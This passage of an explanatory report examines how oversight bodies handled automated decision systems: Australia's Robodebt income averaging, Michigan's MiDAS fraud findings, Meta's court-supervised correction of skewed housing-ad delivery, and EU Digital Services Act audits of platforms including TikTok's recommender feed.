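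The ombudsman came close to identifying the legal problem. He explained that the law required a fortnightly income test and that annual tax data normally lacked the detail for one. He also quoted the department's own guidance that it needed evidence of a legally recoverable debt. But he didn't examine in print whether an average could count as such evidence. Instead, he recommended warning people that averaged debts "may be less accurate". The department could follow this advice in full and still send unlawful bills. Auditors who mainly check a social media company's paperwork on risks have the same limitation.

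### What officials told him

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the later Royal Commission, which Beach quotes, officials told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation, but by March they had written a cabinet proposal that didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

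The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out what the Royal Commission found about the Ombudsman's inquiry. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, met the Ombudsman's representatives on 16 January 2017 and didn't mention the 2014 advice. A departmental lawyer then wrote new advice supporting the scheme. The Royal Commission found that this new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

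Officials eventually gave the Ombudsman both pieces of advice. They said the 2014 lawyers had considered a different plan, which the departments had since revised. This was false, and the officials withheld the instructions to those lawyers, which would have shown this.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in March 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it classed as serious corrupt conduct. It made a similar finding against another official for misleading colleagues in 2015, and cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It didn't recommend prosecuting anyone, because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

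The deception doesn't fully excuse the Ombudsman's report. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports Glenn's testimony that he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. His draft had raised questions about legality, but the final version left them out. The Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, found that he could have kept that text even though the question was unresolved. An ombudsman can't make a binding ruling on the law, but he can write that he has been unable to establish whether a scheme is lawful. A minister would have had trouble presenting that statement as an endorsement.

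### How a critical report protected the scheme

In an appendix, Glenn wrote that the rules behind the debt calculation "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". He was referring to leave pay, allowances and other unusual kinds of income, and meant roughly that the software treated these correctly. He discussed averaging separately, but the sentence reads like legal approval of the whole scheme when quoted alone.

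The National Anti-Corruption Commission, for one, read it that way. Its summary cites that page, and in it the Commission writes that the Ombudsman found the system to be "operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements". The Commission adds that the department had paused the system in January to fix problems and resumed it after the inquiry.

The Royal Commission found that the ombudsman's report gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy" and did "more harm than good", because the scheme's supporters could use it against advocacy groups, journalists and political opponents. That verdict is harsh, since the report also helped some recipients, for instance by getting the compliance team's phone number into the letters. The report clearly made Robodebt easier to defend, though a tougher one might not have stopped the scheme, given how the department treated tribunal rulings.

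The Ombudsman's office then checked whether the department had followed its eight recommendations, all of which the department had accepted. In April 2019 it was pleased to find "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). Seven months later, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. Groves (2025), a legal scholar, notes that the Royal Commission heavily criticised both inquiries.

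### Tribunal rulings without an appeal

People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, who worked there for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the department couldn't enforce Robodebts. He found that averages were too weak as evidence and that recipients didn't have to produce payslips to avoid a debt. In The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), he recalls that the department usually "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy, but it never appealed the rulings against Robodebt.

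The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier and made the cases public. The department avoided the publicity and the risk of a more authoritative ruling by accepting defeat. Each decision settled one person's debt, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

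Courts could set a precedent only after somebody sued. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) argues that the Ombudsman, who can start an investigation without a complaint, should have filled this gap, and that his passive approach left people dependent on the courts.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019. The department wiped her debt, which left little for the court to decide. The Swedish agency later avoided a ruling in a similar way, by switching off its model. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. In September the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging didn't comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded Amato's case. The Federal Court declared her debt invalid because the average couldn't establish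 that she owed anything.

### The Royal Commission and the compensation

A new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022, and Catherine Holmes, a former judge, delivered its findings in July 2023. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. She found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

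The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials be legally required to help the Ombudsman, that important first-tier tribunal decisions be published, and that independent experts have access to the rules behind automated decisions. It also proposed a body to audit such systems for technical soundness, fairness, bias and usability. That remit doesn't include lawfulness, so an auditor that kept to it could leave out the question, as the Ombudsman's inquiry did in 2017. Other recommendations would partly cover this gap by requiring officials to attach legal advice to new proposals sent to cabinet.

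Beach gives the amounts involved:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts claimed from about 433,000 people | $1.763 billion |
| Money collected from about 381,000 of them | $751 million |
| Settlement approved in 2021 | $112 million |
| Additional compensation approved in 2026 | Up to $475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the 2026 settlement | Up to $73.5 million |

The government cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had collected, and the settlements are on top of that. The additional compensation arose because the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen in 2021. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew, or were recklessly indifferent to the risk, that they were acting unlawfully and causing harm. Two claimants applied to reopen the first settlement,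 the parties agreed on new terms in 2025, and Beach approved them on 23 June 2026.

People who paid money they didn't owe can take $1,750 without submitting evidence. Others with an averaged debt can get $1,000 if they show that it caused them loss. Claimants can instead request an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became ill after the death of someone close to them can also request one, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. People whose debts were based on income records they sent in reply to the department's letter get nothing.

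Robodebt's victims had to register for this compensation, unlike the Dutch students, who didn't have to apply for their refunds. According to SBS, about 125,000 claimants registered, less than a third of the number billed. Beach expected the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped. Caulfield (2026) reported in August, in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, that the company that helped finance the reopened case had gone to the appeals court over the $35 million Beach awarded it.

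SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to combine the cancelled debts with the settlements, although the government never collected about $1 billion of those debts. Officials had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits and also accused people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases without staff involvement. MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across every week of the quarter, including weeks without work. It sent people a questionnaire about any resulting discrepancy, often through an online account they no longer checked, and could treat ten days of silence as fraud. The penalty was four times the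 disputed amount, plus interest.

After a federal lawsuit, the agency went back through its fraud findings and published these results in August 2017:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals total about 44,000, or 70% of the cases. A reversal means that the fraud finding couldn't stand, but some of these people may still have received too much money by mistake. The lower rate in the second row suggests that staff caught some errors, though they may also have handled different kinds of cases. The agency's review produced an error rate because the agency, unlike the Australian Ombudsman, had to decide whether each finding was right.

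By the time the agency published the results, it had refunded about US$21 million, in some cases nearly four years after taking the money. Compensation for the wider harm took longer. Claimants sued in 2015, but the state's supreme court didn't confirm until July 2022 that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. Michigan agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October, nine years after MiDAS began.

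## Meta's housing ads: a court-supervised change to ad delivery

Meta's software decides which Facebook and Instagram users see each ad. A person who never sees an ad for a flat usually doesn't know it existed and has no decision to appeal, whereas people who got a Robodebt bill at least knew about it and could dispute it. From June 2022 to June 2026, a US court supervised a change to how the software delivers housing ads, and an outside reviewer checked the results against numerical targets.

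### How a balanced audience becomes a skewed one

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see the ad, for instance every adult within 15 miles of a city, but can rarely pay to reach them all. Each time Meta has a chance to show an eligible person an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

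total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta normally sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

In an invented example, a landlord bids 10, the ad's quality is worth 0.05, and a rival ad has a total value of 0.20. Meta's software predicts a 2% chance that a certain woman will click and a 1% chance that a certain man will. The landlord's ad scores 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the woman and wins, but it scores only 0.15 for the man and loses. If the software generally predicts more clicks from women, the ad's audience will be mostly women, even though the landlord asked to reach everyone. Competition can also skew the audience. If other advertisers pay heavily to reach women, an advertiser with a small budget may reach mostly men.

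*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by a team that included Aleksandra Korolova and Miranda Bogen, compared who saw Facebook ads that the team had bought with very inclusive targeting. The audiences were still skewed, and both the budget and the content of the ad contributed significantly. Later experiments found skewed delivery of job and education ads. Korolova later helped evaluate Meta's remedy from outside the company, and Bogen co-wrote Meta's research paper about it.

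Until then, the company had concentrated on what advertisers could choose. It restricted the targeting of housing, job and credit ads under a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, which Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) calls "historic". The company also modified a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience. Outside researchers later found that the new version still produced biased audiences.

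Meta has since acknowledged that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or zip code. Some advertisers were surprised to learn from ProPublica that they couldn't reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

### What Meta agreed to

The US housing department filed a complaint against the company in 2018 and a formal charge in 2019. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued and settled on the same day. It was the Justice Department's first case over algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied any wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the company had to:

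- stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of 2022
- build a system to reduce the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it, by sex and estimated race
- report every four months on whether the system met agreed targets
- pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

The two sides still had to agree on the targets. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and the dispute would have reopened. They agreed in January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

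Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. If Meta withheld information that Guidehouse considered necessary, the dispute could go to court. The groups that negotiated with Upstart never had that option. However, Guidehouse could only verify whether Meta met its targets, and Meta had to miss them in two consecutive periods before a failure triggered the formal dispute procedure.

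The settlement gave nothing to users who had missed housing ads. Redress would have been very hard to arrange, because even if Meta could identify the groups that had seen too few ads, nobody could tell which person would have rented which home.

### How the system adjusts an ad

Meta calls its remedy the Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here means the gap between two audiences, not the statistical measure of that name. The system works like this:

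1. The advertiser labels the ad as housing. Meta also looks for housing ads without the label.
2. Meta estimates the make-up of the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more, so women's eligible share is 50% if they saw half of all the ads shown to this audience.
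3. While the ad runs, Meta counts how often each group has seen it. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and zip code.
4. It adds random noise to the counts, to keep anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.
5. It calculates the gap between each group's share of the views and its eligible share.
6. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the ad's bid in the next auctions. The model receives the latest gaps and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not that person's sex or race. It has learned from past ads which adjustment is likely to shrink the gaps.

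Meta repeats the last four steps while the ad is running. The gap for sex is

gap = ½ × (difference for women + difference for men)

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% women, but women account for 620 of the first 1,000 views, or 62%. The difference is 12 points for women and 12 for men, so the gap is ½ × (12 + 12) = 12 points. To match the eligible audience, 120 of the 1,000 views would have to move from women to men.

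The model can change only who sees the ad from now on. In the invented auction above, multiplying the bid for the man by 1.6 raises the landlord's score to 10 × 1.6 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, which beats the rival's 0.20. If the next 1,000 views split evenly, women will have 1,120 of the 2,000 total views, and the gap will fall to 6 points. Closing it completely would require 620 of those 1,000 views to go to men.

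### The targets and the reviewer's results

The targets specify what share of housing ads must have a gap of no more than 10 points, and what share no more than 5. They rose in stages during 2023. The table gives the final targets for ads with at least 300 views, along with results from two of the reports called Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Gap | Target | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | May–Aug. 2024 |
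|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points or less | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5 points or less | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10 points or less | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5 points or less | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

For ads with more than 1,000 views, the 10-point targets were 91.7% for sex and 81.0% for race. Meta also met those, reaching 95.1% for sex and 85.5% for race in the later period. Guidehouse verified compliance in each of its first five reports, which cover January 2023 to August 2024.

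The two sides agreed on numerical targets in advance, which avoided the dispute that ended the Upstart monitorship, over how much a company must give up for a fairer result. The targets also left less room for interpretation than the EU's yearly audits of social media feeds, which have none. But the two sides set them after months of testing, so the targets probably reflect what the system could achieve rather than how large a gap the law allows. Even in the later period, about one housing ad in six had a racial gap of more than 10 points.

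Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, so it had limited means of checking those totals.

Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse tested Meta's methods on invented data. Questions about the results led Meta to discover in late 2023 that about a tenth of its audience samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users it had requested. Guidehouse had data on this fault for only the last five weeks of the period, so it extrapolated to the rest. It concluded that the effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met the targets, which was as little as 1.2 points. By mid-2024 the sampling was working as intended.

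The noise is another difficulty. Meta told Guidehouse that noise makes gaps look larger on average, which is plausible, since any counting error makes a gap of zero look bigger than it is. That would make the targets harder for Meta to meet. But Meta can also blame noise for any discrepancy an outsider finds, and Imana and colleagues complain that the company hasn't published how much it adds. They believe Guidehouse didn't know either, but Guidehouse wrote that Meta's agreement with the department on the targets defines the noise settings.

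To estimate race, Meta assigns a person to a single group if the estimated probability reaches 50%, whereas the Upstart monitor split uncertain cases between groups. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cutoff but accepted it as standard practice.

### An independent test

Guidehouse checked how large the remaining gaps were. Measuring how much the system had reduced them required running the same ad with and without it.

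Imana and colleagues did this with only an ordinary advertiser's access. An unlabelled housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each ad once with no label and once labelled as housing, which switched the system on. They did this for three audiences, testing race and sex separately, which made 36 pairs. Each run lasted 24 hours on a budget of $20, so the whole comparison cost $1,440.

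The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. The audiences had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore included only Black people from some regions and only white people from others, and inferred viewers' race from their region.

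The system reduced the racial gap from more than 10 points in all 18 comparisons to less than 10 points in all 18, and to less than 5 in 15 of them. It had less room to reduce the gap by sex, which was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 cases without the system.

One step in the analysis was somewhat circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. But that average was 42% Black and 55% female, close to the make-up of the accounts Meta had matched to the people on the researchers' lists, so the circularity probably doesn't explain much of the result.

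The improvement made ads more expensive. Ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The two versions of each ad went to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so differences in competition may have affected individual results. None of the ads was for housing, where these effects could be larger or smaller.

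Meta could perhaps have avoided this cost. The researchers split each $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so Meta would have to do the splitting for them. It would then be openly using race to decide who sees a housing ad, and its lawyers might well object. The researchers present the method only as evidence that cheaper options exist.

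### How Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone

The easiest way to reduce a gap is to show the ad less often to the group that sees it most. Critics call this levelling down. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta can meet the targets this way. Imana and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, the system reached fewer people in both groups. They suggest requiring that total views not fall.

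The targets also count views rather than people. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the gap is zero.

Every ad with enough views also counts equally, whether a thousand people see it or a million. Since 80.1% of ads must have a racial gap within 10 points, Meta could in principle meet the target with small ads, without changing how it delivers the largest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. They found no evidence that Meta favours small ads in this way, but recommended separate targets for small and large advertisers, and a check by the reviewer.

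In Meta's defence, the Justice Department negotiated these measures and could have asked for different ones. Meta researchers Mashayekhi and colleagues (2023) wrote that even experts have struggled to define what fairness should mean in particular settings. The Justice Department said in 2023 that the system would substantially reduce the gaps, and the independent test supports this for race.

### Ads and countries outside the fix

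The settlement covered only housing ads in the United States, and only gaps by sex and estimated race. The Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination based on religion, disability, national origin and family status, but the system doesn't measure those.

Meta voluntarily extended the system further. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Meta, October 2023) announced that the system covered US job and credit ads and would cover housing and job ads in Canada by the end of that month. Meta also planned to include ads for other US financial products, such as insurance, from 2025.

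The voluntary version seems to have been much weaker. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad with each label on three audiences. Black users accounted for 60–65% of the views without the system, 55–60% when the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when it was labelled as housing. Testing a single ad isn't enough to establish how the system treated job and credit ads generally. But Meta hadn't published any targets for those ads, and no reviewer had to check how the system treated them.

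The system never covered education ads, despite the evidence of skewed delivery, or ordinary product ads. Meta announced no such system outside the US and Canada. As of May 2026, Meta's rules for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories*, restrict the targeting of housing, job and financial ads in Europe as well, but targeting limits had already proved insufficient in the US.

### After court supervision ended

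The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending Meta's obligation to run the system and the court's power to enforce the terms. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system is still in use. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded almost no change in Meta's help page on housing ads between 28 June and 1 August, but that page doesn't cover the delivery system.

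Even the later years of supervision are poorly documented. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five reports from the reviewer, the last covering the period to August 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so it doesn't show how the system performed in the final 22 months of supervision.

The department could bring a new case over Meta's conduct since the settlement, but this seems unlikely while federal policy gives disparate impact cases low priority. Anyone who can buy ads can still repeat the paired test, in which the 18 racial comparisons cost $720. But if a new test showed that Meta had switched the system off, the company would no longer be breaking its agreement.

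## Social media feeds in the EU: yearly audits paid for by the platforms

Unlike the reviewer of Meta's housing ads, auditors of social media feeds in the EU have no agreed numbers to compare the results with. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest services to look for and reduce systemic risks, which are harms they may cause to society, such as to public health, elections or fundamental rights. The law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the auditors, whom the platforms choose and pay, have to judge whether the platforms have done enough.

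These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) points out that passing the threshold depends only on size and does not imply wrongdoing. Nineteen services took part in the first round of audits, and most had already been ranking posts, videos or products for years. The Commission has kept adding others, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT as the August 2026 additions.

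### The yearly cycle

1. The platform assesses the systemic risks of its service, including those from its recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees.
2. It takes measures to reduce them, which have to be reasonable, proportionate and effective.
3. An outside firm audits the platform's compliance and gives an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the firm has to recommend specific changes.
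4. The platform responds in an implementation report. It can decline a recommendation if it explains why.
5. It publishes these documents without the confidential parts, usually in late November.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these services and can act without waiting for an audit. It can request information, open a formal investigation and issue preliminary findings, which the company can contest. A final decision can include a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue. The cycle has no step for redress, so users who want compensation have to sue.

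Platforms must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. This is the only part of the scheme that can catch a problem before it reaches users, and it depends on the platform recognising that a feature qualifies. In 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened an investigation, and TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU.

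Auditors have done little to clarify what "critical" means. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, auditors in at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment. They didn't identify a feature that should have been assessed, which would have required them to set a threshold for "critical".

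### What the first auditors checked

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, auditors gave favourable opinions on 14 services, negative opinions on one (X), and no opinion on the other four.

The auditors based those opinions mostly on procedure. Albert found that they checked whether the platform had documented its process, linked each risk to a measure, and produced paperwork that matched the formal requirements. They mostly recommended clearer policies and better records. A platform could follow all of these recommendations without changing its feed, much as the Australian department could follow the Ombudsman's advice and go on sending unlawful bills.

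The auditors were also reluctant to interpret the law. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes how EY audited Facebook by copying out each legal provision and adding Meta's own definitions of unclear terms, where Meta had provided them. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta defined acting "without undue delay" on users' complaints as acting within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Making these definitions public is useful, but Holznagel found no instance of EY objecting to one.

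EY did some checks on YouTube's software, such as inspecting the code and documentation to see whether the main factors in the recommender system matched the public description. But it said it gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, because algorithms may not work as intended and may contain human biases. KPMG wrote something similar about TikTok, and Deloitte about LinkedIn. Holznagel replies that these are reasons to test an algorithm. The DSA entitles auditors to all relevant data, so they were in a much better position to run such tests than any outside researcher.

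The audit firms had good reasons to be cautious, but those reasons don't justify their favourable opinions. The Commission's rules for audits require tests of algorithms only when the auditor has "reasonable doubts". The duties were also new and had no settled benchmarks, so an auditor who invented a strict standard could easily have been wrong about the law. But if nobody knows what a duty requires, it is as hard to establish that a platform has met it as that it hasn't.

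### Tests of three narrower rules

The DSA also contains more specific rules that are easier to test. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the first audits of four platforms dealt with three of these rules. Under them, platforms must let users change how the recommender system works for them, must not use profiling to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and must not let advertisers use profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, to target people.

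| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed settings | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Ads to minors | Reported that YouTube classified minors correctly, with no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users give | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, and left age checks unexamined |
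| Sensitive data | Advertisers can't select such categories | The contract makes advertisers responsible for their data | Tested a filter that blocks ads containing forbidden keywords |

Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors, which is stricter than the law requires. But a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 still gets the ads shown to adults, and an auditor who accepts the stated age won't notice. The keyword filter has a weakness also seen in lending, where a permitted variable can stand in for a forbidden one. An advertiser that can't target people with diabetes may still be able to target people who watch videos about blood sugar.

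KPMG, TikTok's auditor, was the most open about what it couldn't establish. Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG acknowledged such limits. Other platforms received positive conclusions despite comparable difficulties. Platforms that can choose their auditor therefore have some reason to prefer one that discloses fewer of these limits.

The researchers recommend that auditors use simulated accounts. For example, an auditor could create two accounts with the same interests, one behaving like a 15-year-old and the other like a 30-year-old, and compare the ads they receive. The study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential parts may describe better tests. Even so, readers of the public reports cannot tell a thorough check from a superficial one.

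### Duties under investigation

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six provisions in its audit of TikTok. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion. For both platforms, these provisions included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect minors. The Commission was investigating the platforms, and the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the big accounting firms, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

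The stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for the practice. The DSA has no exemption for duties under investigation, and platforms can remove sensitive material from the public version of a report. Meta had not obstructed the work either, since EY wrote that it had cooperated fully.

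Holznagel has the better argument. An auditor may always lack evidence that someone else has, and it can say so while still reporting what it found. The practice also means that the public gets independent opinions mainly on the duties where the Commission doesn't suspect a problem.

### How X changed auditor

The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions against the industry advice. It concluded that X had failed in its duties to properly assess how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks, and to reduce them. No other auditor gave a negative opinion on either duty.

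X told FTI that it had assessed the data-related risks separately, but couldn't produce the assessment. FTI also criticised how X presented its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", which leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider the policy's risks too, because posts that stay online can still do harm. Every other service passed the check on keeping supporting documents, but FTI gave no conclusion for X because it couldn't verify that X had kept the documents or had ever written them.

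FTI's criticisms were also largely procedural. They concerned analysis that X hadn't done, and FTI didn't measure any harm from the feed. X's result may have been worse because its auditor was stricter, but X may also have complied less than the other platforms.

X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that nobody yet knew exactly what the law required, and that FTI's view might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round of audits, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

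The DSA required X to assess how its recommender system affects systemic risks, whatever the Commission decided about the details. X's argument about a conflicting decision has some merit, since redesigning a risk process twice would be wasteful. X also broke no rule by changing auditors, and some other EU audit laws require companies to do so periodically to keep auditors independent. Of the 19 original services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the two rounds. Nobody outside X can prove why it switched, but X could easily have predicted that BDO would withhold its opinion. Upstart, by contrast, had agreed not to dismiss its monitor without good cause.

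The switch also shows why a rising share of favourable opinions is poor evidence that platforms are improving. In the first round, auditors reached an overall view on systemic risk for 15 services, and 14 of those views (93%) were favourable. If X's negative opinions become disclaimers and the other opinions stay the same, the share rises to 14 out of 14, even if no feed has changed.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. Its investigation of X's systemic risks was still open at the time, and the Commission has since extended it to X's new Grok-based feed.

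### The third round

Platforms began publishing the third round of risk reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the round on 1 December, when some reports were still missing. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat, for example, added the risks of under-13s getting onto the platform and of criminals recruiting children there.

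Clearer guidelines give auditors a standard to measure against, but they don't make a platform comply. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row because the site still refuses to verify every visitor's age. Pornhub argues that age checks would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument, but only the Commission or a court can force Pornhub to change.

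Many of the figures in the new reports measure what a platform did, but not whether it was enough. For example, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform.

On 4 December the Commission asked the public for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which it plans to finish by November 2027. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists provisions the evaluation will cover, including complaint handling and codes of conduct. The list doesn't mention the audits, though it isn't exhaustive.

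### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to addictive design, including autoplay and endless scrolling, and in July to weak protection for minors' accounts. The November findings concerned the "For You" feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which users who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed this risk nor done enough to reduce it.

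In its first audit, KPMG had reached no conclusion on either duty or on the duty to protect minors, so the auditor and the regulator did not disagree. For two years after that audit, anyone who wanted an independent view of TikTok's feed had to use other sources.

The Commission tested much more than the auditors did. Its investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the suspected harm comes from repetition. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. This also prevents outsiders from checking the methods, although TikTok has the right to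 see and challenge the evidence.

The investigators found that TikTok's "dispersion" system, a safeguard meant to vary the feed, was ineffective. They also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk assessment for 2025, in which the company had recognised the problem. TikTok calls such videos "Concentrated Content" and groups them with other risks, such as dangerous challenges, in one category. It rated that category's risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of the evidence for the lower rating was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion is meant to limit the repetition of videos that don't break the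 rules, such as the fifth video a teenager gets about feeling worthless, so the removals can't show whether it works. The assessment also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows.

TikTok could have measured the effect directly. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review. According to the report, TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. His feed had been showing him one video after another about sadness and suicide. Whether or not it was right to withhold a safety feature from children, the control group provided the comparison that late audits usually lack. An auditor entitled to all relevant data could request such results.

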